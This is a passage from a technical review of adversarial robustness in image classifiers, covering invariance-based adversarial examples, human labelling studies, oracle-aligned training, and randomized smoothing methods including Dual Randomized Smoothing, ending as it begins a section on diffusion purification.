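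Suppose the norm is misaligned at a picture x. Let x₂ be the nearest picture with a different label, at distance ε*(x) from x. Because of the misalignment, some picture x₁ has the same label as x but is farther away than x₂. If the training budget is below ε*(x), x₁ lies outside it, so even a network that is perfectly robust within the budget may still be too sensitive and misclassify x₁. If the budget is above ε*(x), x₂ lies inside it, so a perfectly robust network is too invariant and wrongly gives x₂ the label of x.

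The error is certain above ε*(x) but only possible below it, where the network may still classify x₁ correctly for other reasons, as people do. The argument therefore shows that robustness within a norm budget is an incomplete goal, but not that every classifier must make one error or the other.

Because ε*(x) also depends on the picture's contrast, one budget for a whole dataset will be too large for some pictures and too small for others.

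Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned distance, the obvious remedy, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, anyone could take one example of each class and label a new picture by the nearest example, which by the definition of alignment always belongs to the right class. Conversely, with a perfect classifier, anyone could build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two pictures to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't.

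The lemma concerns perfect alignment, which requires every photograph of a cat to be closer to every other photograph of a cat than to any photograph of a dog. A defence only has to compare different changes to the same picture, so an approximate distance measure may be good enough.

### Altered digits

To test real networks, Tramèr and colleagues needed pictures whose correct label had changed under a perturbation within a known budget. They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks already resisted fairly large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training digits of other classes for a close match, trying small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then moved the test digit's pixel values towards the match as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced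 the budget.

Forty people labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L∞ budget of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞ budget of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ budget of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞ budget of 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| About 26 pixels changed by any amount, by program | 55% |

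These shares are minimums, since a more skilful editor might have changed more labels. In this sample, at least a quarter of the digits had an ε*(x) at or below the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, and nearly nine in ten had one at or below 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network that was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate under perturbations of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered at 0.4, the network kept the original label for 96%. Its labels matched people's on only 63% of these digits (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the hand-altered ones. The guarantee is correct, but it only ensures that the network's answer stays the same, which doesn't help when the alteration makes people see a different digit.

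Other robust networks had the same weakness. In the next table, the middle columns give robust accuracy in the usual sense, and the last two show how often each network matched the labels people gave to digits after a program altered them. Binary-ABS is a defence that first turns every pixel black or white.

| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | At 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | At 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
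| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

The agreement figures are based on a few dozen digits, and even the undefended network did badly. But every robust network in the study agreed with people less often than the undefended one did.

Binary-ABS, like the rounding classifier that Shaeiri and colleagues found to be optimal for idealised digits, rounds away every stroke that an attacker with a budget of 0.4 adds to a black background, even if people can see the stroke clearly. Such a classifier would therefore get nearly all the successful hand alterations wrong. The conclusion that a good MNIST classifier should handle a budget of 0.4 almost as well as 0.3 holds only if the original label is still correct.

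Training at a small budget can also cause errors on larger perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it agreed with people less often than the undefended network did on alterations of 0.3 and above. It had become too invariant at a size where training gave it almost no protection. This can happen because robust accuracy depends on the single most damaging direction, whereas the program altered the digits without regard to any network.

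### How a network can be too robust and still accurate

All these networks classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues use a toy model to explain how this is possible. In a version with two numbers per picture, x₁ is either 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The other number, x₂, is either 1 or −1. In the real world it has almost nothing to do with the label, but in a curated dataset its sign matches the label 99% of the time.

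A classifier that uses only x₂ is right on 99% of this dataset, and no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its prediction. But a perturbation slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁, which changes the true label. At a budget of 0.99, the classifier has 99% robust accuracy, even though an attacker can make it disagree with the oracle on every picture.

In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may act like x₂. It predicts 8s fairly well in this dataset, even under perturbations of 0.4, but is presumably a poor guide to 8s in general. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the training set contains few pictures on which this shortcut would fail.

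Varying such features during training should make networks rely on them less. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained classifiers directly on altered digits. Ordinary adversarial training on MNIST raised robust accuracy at perturbation size 0.3 from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered agreement with people on hand-altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both perturbed and altered digits gave a compromise of 79.0% robust accuracy and 71.0% agreement. Each figure comes from only 100 pictures.

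It also depended on human labels for the 500 altered digits used in training. When Rauter and colleagues retrained an ordinary network with labels assigned by the program, its accuracy on clean digits fell to 7.9%. The program cannot detect which of its alterations have worked, and in the earlier experiment most of its L∞ alterations had failed.

### Do people relabel photographs?

Tramèr and colleagues had only scattered examples of perturbations that change what a photograph shows. They cited work by Sharif and colleagues in which L∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also suspected that training at 32/255, as Shaeiri and colleagues had done, already made networks too invariant. They expected the problem to become visible once networks for photographs were robust enough.

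*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found signs that perturbations within the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can change what a picture shows. The team's best network kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 perturbed pictures that the network got wrong. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time.

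The researchers classed 727 of these pictures as invalid, meaning that at most one of the four raters gave the original label and none did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters made the same mistake as the network, so the perturbation had apparently made the picture look like another object. The rest were ambiguous.

A few perturbations within the standard budget therefore change a picture's true label. About 280 of the 10,000 test pictures clearly changed class. The invalid pictures account for 28% of the network's errors, so most of what a robust network gets wrong at 8/255 is still a real mistake. Leaving the invalid pictures out raises the network's accuracy only from 73.7% to 79.5%.

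Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole set of attacked pictures. The team expects networks to stop improving near that level, however much computing power goes into training. The estimate assumes that people would correctly classify every picture the network did. It also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network, and pictures designed to fool people might fool them more often. All these figures are weakly supported because they rely on only three raters, who were members of the research team. The raters also misclassified more than a tenth of the unperturbed originals, so the attack did not cause all their errors.

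An anecdote in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) points the same way. Fort showed a lecture audience two pictures attacked at 8/255 and had them choose from a short list of classes. The audience mostly agreed with the model that the picture of a house showed a road and the picture of the sea showed a mountain. Two pictures are weak evidence, and a short list of options makes agreement more likely.

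The evidence is much stronger for large perturbations on ImageNet. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. The largest perturbations in the main tests had an L2 length of 30, which is ten times the usual ImageNet budget but less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs.

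Neither random noise of length 30 nor attacks designed on an ordinary ResNet-50 had much effect on people's answers. But when the researchers designed the attacks on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. When the attacks targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

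The participants had to choose one of the nine categories, so the 90% figure may include pictures in which they recognised nothing. The 60% figure is better evidence that people saw a different animal. It also confirms that perturbations of the same L2 length can either preserve or change people's labels, which is the premise of the argument against a single budget.

Whether a large perturbation changes what people see depends partly on the network it was designed to fool. Faint patterns that mean nothing to people are enough to fool an ordinary network, but fooling a less sensitive one requires changing more of the visible content. When Paiton and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, boats that it misclassified as cars had acquired shapes like wheels. As networks become more robust, people will therefore probably make more of the same errors as the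 networks under large perturbations.

Recordings from a monkey's brain also suggest that adversarially trained networks are not much more sensitive to perturbations than natural vision. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive to small L2 perturbations as these sites, while units in adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. This is only indirect evidence about labels, because the monkey did not have to identify anything.

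### Pictures that no longer show anything

A large perturbation can also leave a picture unrecognisable, which the definition of invariance-based examples excludes. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for perturbations of at least a given L2 length that didn't change the network's answer. At length 16 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still gave every picture its original label with almost full confidence. Five people recognised only 8% of the pictures and chose "cannot tell" for 83%. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes similar pictures for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They differ greatly from the original photograph, but the network's output for the original class is just as high as it was for the photograph.

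Borji's attack worked equally well on an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy. Borji concludes that resistance to small attacks is unrelated to this weakness, but the attack succeeded almost every time on every network compared, so the test could not have shown a difference. The right answer is also unclear, since an ordinary classifier cannot answer "none". Still, the result fits the finding by Salvatore and colleagues that class regions include vast numbers of pictures that look like noise.

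*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a method that starts from any two photographs and finds a picture that looks nearly identical to the second, while common networks remain confident that it belongs to the class of the first. The picture is an invariance-based example relative to the first photograph, with no limit on the size of the change, and an ordinary small adversarial perturbation of the second. Unless the perturbation budget is fixed, the same mistake can therefore be described as either excessive invariance or excessive sensitivity.

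### Training that lets the label change

Standard adversarial training at 16/255 trains the network to answer "frog" even when the attack has made a frog look partly like a deer. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the large loss of accuracy on clean pictures to this conflict between the label and the picture. Their Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training treats perturbations that should preserve the label a person would give differently from those that may change it. Paying people to label the perturbed pictures during training would be far too expensive, so the method uses the network itself in their place.

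The method builds on TRADES and AWP, but its penalty compares the network's output on the perturbed picture with a target that is not always the output for the clean picture. The budget stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then rises steadily to 16/255. Until it reaches 12/255, the target is always the output for the clean picture, because Addepalli and colleagues regard perturbations up to that size as imperceptible. In the last quarter of training, the method alternates between two kinds of perturbed picture.

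For the label-preserving kind, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

L(x + δ, y) − λ·LPIPS(x, x + δ).

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which measures the distance between two pictures using the features they produce inside a network. Earlier studies had found that this distance matches human judgements of similarity well. The second term penalises perturbations that change how the picture looks, and its weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during this phase. The target is still the output for the clean picture.

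This distance could separate label-preserving from label-changing perturbations when computed with an adversarially trained network, but not with an ordinarily trained one, which is the usual choice. Addepalli and colleagues therefore compute it with a running average of the network they are training.

For the label-changing kind, the method first finds a perturbation δ̂ at a reference budget of at least 16/255, where the picture may resemble another class. It then cuts δ̂ back to the current budget and trains the network towards a mixed target,

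α·p(x) + (1 − α)·p(x + δ̂),

where p is the network's list of class probabilities and α falls from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the network gives the clean picture a 90% probability of being a frog and 5% of being a deer, and gives the strongly perturbed picture 10% and 80%. With α at 0.8, the target for the picture in between is 74% frog and 20% deer. The network may become less certain, but "frog" is still the preferred answer.

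This gets around the lemma by accepting an imperfect distance from an imperfect classifier. The weakness is that the network's own output helps determine what counts as a mistake. If it wrongly classifies the strongly perturbed picture as a deer, the mixed target trains it to keep some of that error. Addepalli and colleagues checked example pictures by eye but did not test on people whether the perturbations preserve or change labels. They prove that some value of λ makes the first kind label-preserving. But when λ is large enough, the best perturbation changes almost nothing, so the proof does not show that the value they used preserves labels.

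### Results at both sizes

The table compares the method with AWP, the strongest earlier method in the study. The gradient-free column combines the Square and RayS attacks. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Network and method | No attack | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% | 19.2% |
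| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: Oracle-Aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10: AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% | 23.1% |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10: Oracle-Aligned | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette: AWP | 82.7% | 57.4% | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette: Oracle-Aligned | 83.0% | 59.3% | 48.0% | 31.8% |

The method gains one to two points at 8/255 and about three points under AutoAttack at 16/255, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The standard deviation across three training runs on CIFAR-10 was below 0.2 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. They are still modest, and on CIFAR-10 even the larger network classifies only about a quarter of the pictures correctly at 16/255.

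The method's gain over AWP at 16/255 comes from the larger training budget and other changes to the training recipe, not from the oracle-aligned parts. Those parts, which let the label change, mainly recover accuracy on clean pictures. Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without the perceptual distance and the mixed target, so that every perturbed picture had to keep its original label. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by three points, but accuracy at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9% under the gradient-based GAMA attack and from 31.2% to 32.0% under Square. AWP scored 19.7% and 28.5% in the same tests.

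One result does fit the idea of oracle alignment. The method's lead over AWP was greater on high-contrast pictures, where the original label is more likely to remain correct. In the examples Addepalli and colleagues show, high-contrast pictures keep their apparent class under larger perturbations than low-contrast ones.

Addepalli and colleagues judge robustness at 16/255 mainly by the gradient-free attacks Square and RayS. They argue that gradient-based attacks of this size on a robust network often add features of another class, so a changed answer may be correct. They think Square and RayS produce strong perturbations without changing the correct label. The experiments by Gaziv and colleagues support the claim about gradient-based attacks, at least for larger perturbations on ImageNet.

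But gradient-free attacks are usually weaker, and an attacker who has the gradients can use them to look for label-preserving perturbations, as this method does during training. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, accuracy at 16/255 is 29.6% under the gradient-free attacks and 22.1% under AutoAttack. Some of the pictures behind that gap may have changed class, while others may still show the original object and be ordinary errors that the weaker attacks missed.

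The method beats AWP under both kinds of attack, so the dispute is only about how robust it is. Its accuracy against label-preserving perturbations probably lies between the two figures. People could narrow the range by labelling the pictures that AutoAttack produces at 16/255, as Bartoldson and colleagues did at 8/255.

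## Can one noise level guarantee robustness at both small and large radii?

The certified radii of Lipschitz networks are mostly small. Randomized smoothing can certify larger ones and works with any classifier. Its main setting is the level of random noise, and the level that works best differs between small and large radii.

### How noise produces a guarantee

The method turns an ordinary "base" classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To label a picture, g makes many copies of it and adds Gaussian noise to each, changing every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. It then runs f on all the copies and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the top class with probability p, the answer of g stays the same within an L2 distance of

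R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1 at p = 0.841 and 2 at p = 0.977.

The proof starts from the fact that moving a picture by δ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so f cannot give entirely different answers on them. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most from the move. It has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and even then the top class keeps a probability of

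Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. The argument uses nothing about f except p, so f can be a network of any size or design. For the same reason, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 typically has an L2 length of about 14, but it can only certify radii below 1.

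For a neural network, p has no exact formula, so it must be estimated by running the network on many noisy copies of the picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this as one of the method's two main limitations. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet, and computed a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ, the largest any picture can get, however robust the classifier is. With 10,000 copies, the maximum is 3.2σ.

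### What the certificate covers

The guarantee is for L2 perturbations. To get an L∞ guarantee, the L2 radius must be divided by √d, where d is the input dimension, as in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020). Covering the standard L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 therefore takes an L2 radius of 1.74.

Within the radius, the answer stays the same even if the perturbation changes what the picture shows. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and it describes an ideal g that votes over infinitely many copies. A system in use votes over perhaps 100 and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the system abstain by choosing a perturbation within the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. Even without an attack, their system with σ = 0.25 on ImageNet abstained on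 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000.

Each certificate applies only to the image for which it was computed. An attacker who perturbs an image beyond its certified radius may produce another image that has a wrong label and a large certified radius. A large radius is therefore not evidence that an incoming image is free of tampering.

### Small noise or large noise

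The formula gives the top-class probability needed for any radius. "Out of reach" means that even 100,000 unanimous copies would not be enough.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.841 | 0.977 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.977 | out of reach |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.977 |

To certify a radius of 0.5, the base classifier must classify nearly 98% of the noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25, but only 69% at σ = 1. Certifying a radius of 2 at σ = 0.25 would take about 10¹⁶ noisy copies, all given the same label. By the usual L2 budgets, radii of 1 and 2 are large on CIFAR-10 but small on ImageNet.

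In the table, the radius grows with the noise for a given p, but p falls as the noise grows, because noise hides the details that distinguish one class from another. At σ = 1, the typical change to a pixel value is as large as the whole range from black to white. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that a picture's certified radius at first grows with σ, then shrinks and finally drops to zero. A class region that is narrow around the picture disappears at a lower σ, since most of the noisy copies land outside it. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures with a correct label and a sufficient radius, so a larger radius doesn't improve it if the label is wrong, as *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes.

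### Cleaning the noisy copies

Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining by putting a denoiser, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the guarantee still holds when f is the denoiser and classifier combined. A poor denoiser lowers p and shortens the radius, but it can't make the certificate false. This is the main difference from purification without a certificate, which is only as trustworthy as the attacks used to test it.

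Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many steps. In training they see pictures at every noise level, each with a step number t, and a factor αₜ that sets how much of the original picture remains. The method picks the step at which

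(1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ²,

scales the noisy copy to match, applies the denoiser once and passes the result to the classifier.

Running all the remaining steps gave sharper pictures but lower accuracy, because the standard procedure adds fresh noise at each step and the model then adds details absent from the original. A newer procedure that adds no noise did better than a single step. Training on many noise levels also helped. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a classifier was right on 72% of pictures cleaned by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60% of pictures cleaned by a model trained only at that noise level.

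Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 ImageNet pictures at three noise levels, using 10,000 copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Each noise level is best over part of the range of radii. Raising the noise from 0.25 to 1 allows 29.5% of pictures to be certified at a radius of 2, but lowers certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 21 percentage points. These results are strong for a certified defence. At a radius of 1, the smoothed system certifies 54.3% of pictures, more than twice as many as LipNeXt, although it uses far more computation and a classifier pretrained on additional pictures.

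The benefit of the diffusion model shrinks as the radius grows. At a radius of 3, the usual ImageNet budget, the best earlier methods certified over 20% of images, compared with 13.1% for the diffusion-based method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very heavy noise the denoiser sometimes fills in features of another class, which mislead the classifier.

### Varying the noise from picture to picture

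Papers on smoothing often report the best figure in each column of such a table. Jeong and Shin (2023) object in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that no actual classifier achieves the curve these figures form, because someone would have to know in advance which σ to use for each image.

They also found evidence that choosing σ automatically could work. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion-based classifier at σ = 1 misclassified 51.4% of unperturbed images. The wrong answer had a probability of at most one half in 43.8% of all images, and a higher probability in only 7.6%. When the noise was too strong for an image, it could therefore usually be detected from a close vote.

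Letting a function σ(x) set the noise for each picture can invalidate the certificate. The theorem compares two pictures under the same noise, but an attacker who changes the picture may also change σ. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) still lists this as a pitfall of existing methods.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that several early methods of this kind had no valid guarantee. They also calculated how much σ may differ between an image and its neighbours. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999, a neighbour whose σ is below 95.3% of the image's cannot be certified, however close it is. On ImageNet the limit is 99.4%.

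These limits are so strict because in high dimensions nearly all Gaussian noise of a given σ has almost the same length. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of 27.7, give or take about 0.35. Lowering σ by 5% shortens it by 1.4, so the two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap, and we can infer almost nothing about how f classifies one set from how it classifies the other.

One valid solution is to certify every σ that the attacker could cause. In *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a network to predict σ and take the median of its predictions over noisy copies of the input, which limits how far an attacker can shift σ. The certified radius is the smallest radius across all the σ values still possible, and it is zero if any of them gives a wrong answer or an abstention.

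Jeong and Shin instead use a cascade, which first tries the largest σ and accepts the answer if its probability is clearly above one half. Otherwise it repeats the test at the next smaller σ. The certificate has to allow for an attacker who makes one of the earlier, undecided classifiers confident in a wrong class. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of the ordinary radius at the σ where the cascade stopped and the distance at which any wrong class could first reach a majority at a larger σ.

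On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy with σ = 1 alone was 48.6% at radius 0 and 6.4% at radius 2. Using the cascade and a fine-tuned denoiser together raised these to 79.6% and 8.8%. The fine-tuned denoiser without the cascade reached 52.6% and 8.8%, so the cascade accounted for most of the gain at radius 0 but none at radius 2.

The cascade stops at the largest σ that produces a majority, even if a smaller σ would certify a larger radius. Suppose an image's top class has a probability of 0.55 at σ = 1 and 0.99 at σ = 0.25. The cascade certifies a radius of at most 0.13 at σ = 1, although σ = 0.25 would have given 0.58.

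### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, aim to choose the σ with the largest radius for each picture. Their theorem allows σ to vary as long as it is constant near the picture. Suppose σ(x) has the same value everywhere within a distance Rσ of a picture x₀, and let R be the ordinary certified radius at that value. Then the label of every picture x with

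‖x − x₀‖ < min(Rσ, R)

is the same as the label of x₀. The proof is short, because within Rσ every picture gets the same noise and the usual guarantee applies. The limits found by Súkeník and colleagues do not matter here, since they concern neighbours with different values of σ. But σ must jump somewhere, and pictures close to a jump get only a tiny radius.

The remaining problem is to prove that σ is constant near a given picture. According to Sun and colleagues, earlier methods, including *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, did this by storing regions of constant σ as pictures arrived. The result for one picture could then depend on which pictures came before it, and the system could not process pictures in parallel.

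Dual Randomized Smoothing treats the choice of σ as a second classification problem. An extra network, the variance estimator, assigns each image a σ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. This network is also smoothed, with a fixed noise level of 1, so the standard formula gives a radius Rσ within which its choice is certified not to change. The main classifier is then smoothed with the chosen σ and has its own certified radius, and the final radius is the smaller of the two.

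For example, suppose the estimator chooses σ = 1 on 80% of an image's noisy copies, which gives Rσ = 0.84. If the main classifier then has a top-class probability of 0.95, its own radius is 1.64, and the final radius is the smaller value, 0.84. If the estimator instead chooses σ = 0.25 on 90% of the copies, Rσ is 1.28. With a top-class probability of 0.99, the classifier's radius is 0.58, which is also the final radius.

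Either certificate could be wrong, so their failure probabilities add up. Allowing 0.05% for each keeps the total at the usual 0.1% and barely reduces the radius. With σ = 1, 100,000 copies and an estimated probability of 0.8, the radius falls from 0.8277 to 0.8267.

### Training the variance estimator

To create training labels for the estimator, Sun and colleagues certify every training picture at each candidate σ and record the radii R₁, R₂ and so on. Simply using the best σ as the label would treat all mistakes as equally bad. If the three radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, a wrong choice loses everything, whereas with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 it hardly matters. They therefore use soft labels,

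yᵢ = exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ),

which put 71% of the weight on the best σ in the first case and 36% in the second.

Another loss term penalises the estimator when its choice of σ varies between noisy copies of the same image. This makes it choose the best σ less often but increases Rσ, which helps at large radii and hurts slightly at small ones. Finally, they fine-tune the main classifier on denoised images, each at the σ the estimator chose for it.

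Making the labels takes the most computation. On ImageNet, it took 128 graphics processors about 42 hours, even with only 100 noisy copies per picture at each noise level. The whole CIFAR-10 procedure took about 20 hours on a single processor.

### Results by radius

The next two tables give certified accuracy in percent, with 10,000 noisy copies per picture. The fixed noise levels use the method of Carlini and colleagues without fine-tuning, and the cascade is the one by Jeong and Shin. (Versions of the paper by Sun and colleagues differ by a point or so on CIFAR-10. The figures here match the gains in its abstract.)

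| CIFAR-10 | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Dual | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 |

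The fine-tuned dual system certifies more pictures than the cascade at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1, by 6.1, 5.7 and 3.4 percentage points (relative gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7%). The cascade certifies more at radius 0. The dual system took 22.6 seconds on average to certify a picture, 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for a fixed σ. The cascade averaged 20.2 seconds but took 42.2 for pictures that went through all three noise levels.

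Fixed noise with σ = 0.5 beats the fine-tuned dual system by 3 to 4 points at every radius in the table up to 1, even without fine-tuning. But the dual system still certifies some pictures at radii where σ = 0.5 certifies none. The average certified radius over all test pictures is roughly 0.63 for the dual system and 0.61 for σ = 0.5, so the gain in total robustness is slight.

The fine-tuned dual system does better than a fixed σ of 1 at every radius, by 22 points at radius 0 and about 2 points at radius 2. Much of this gain comes from fine-tuning. Without it, the dual system does worse than σ = 1 at radii of 1.5 and 2.

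| ImageNet | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

On ImageNet, the dual system's relative gains over the cascade are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, where it used either σ = 0.5 or σ = 1 for each input. (One version of the paper shows a much larger lead because its figures for the cascade come from Jeong and Shin, who used a different classifier.) At radius 2, however, the dual system certifies 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for the cascade and 24.0% for a fixed σ of 1.

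The variance estimator is the likely cause. To certify a radius of 2, it has to choose σ = 1 on almost 98% of copies that already carry noise of σ = 1. The estimator therefore struggles with heavy noise, the same problem the method was meant to reduce for the classifier. Its task is easier, because it has two or three options instead of 1,000 and some mistakes do little harm, but it still limits the final radius.

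At every radius in the ImageNet table, one of the two fixed noise levels does better than the dual system, so someone who knows the size of the expected attack would do better with the fixed level that suits it. The dual system is useful when the size is unknown, because it avoids both the zero at radius 2 and the 18-point loss at radius 0. None of the radii in the table reaches the usual ImageNet budget. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned dual system certifies 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, which is just large enough to cover the standard L∞ budget.

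Sun and colleagues also used the estimator to choose between separate classifiers, one specialised for σ = 0.25 and one for σ = 1. Better specialised classifiers produced a better combined system, so the method can benefit from future improvements to either one.

The designer still has to choose which noise levels to offer, and this choice partly brings back the trade-off between small and large radii. Without fine-tuning, a CIFAR-10 system limited to σ = 0.25 and 0.5 certifies 48.4% of images at radius 0.5 and none at 1.75 or above. Adding σ = 1 allows certification at those larger radii but lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 41.3%. Adding a fourth level, σ = 0.75, lowers certified accuracy at every radius tested.

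## How does purification fare as perturbations grow?

Most research on purification studies methods that lack the certificates of denoised smoothing and clean each image only once or a few times. Unlike adversarial training, these methods don't require choosing a perturbation budget for training, so they might cope better with perturbations of unforeseen size. However, their robust accuracy can only be measured by attacking them, and the early attacks were much too weak.

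### Drowning a perturbation in noise

The best-known method is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It puts a pretrained diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. The first step mixes the incoming picture x with Gaussian noise z, up to a chosen time t* between 0 and 1:

x(t*) = √α·x + √(1 − α)·z,

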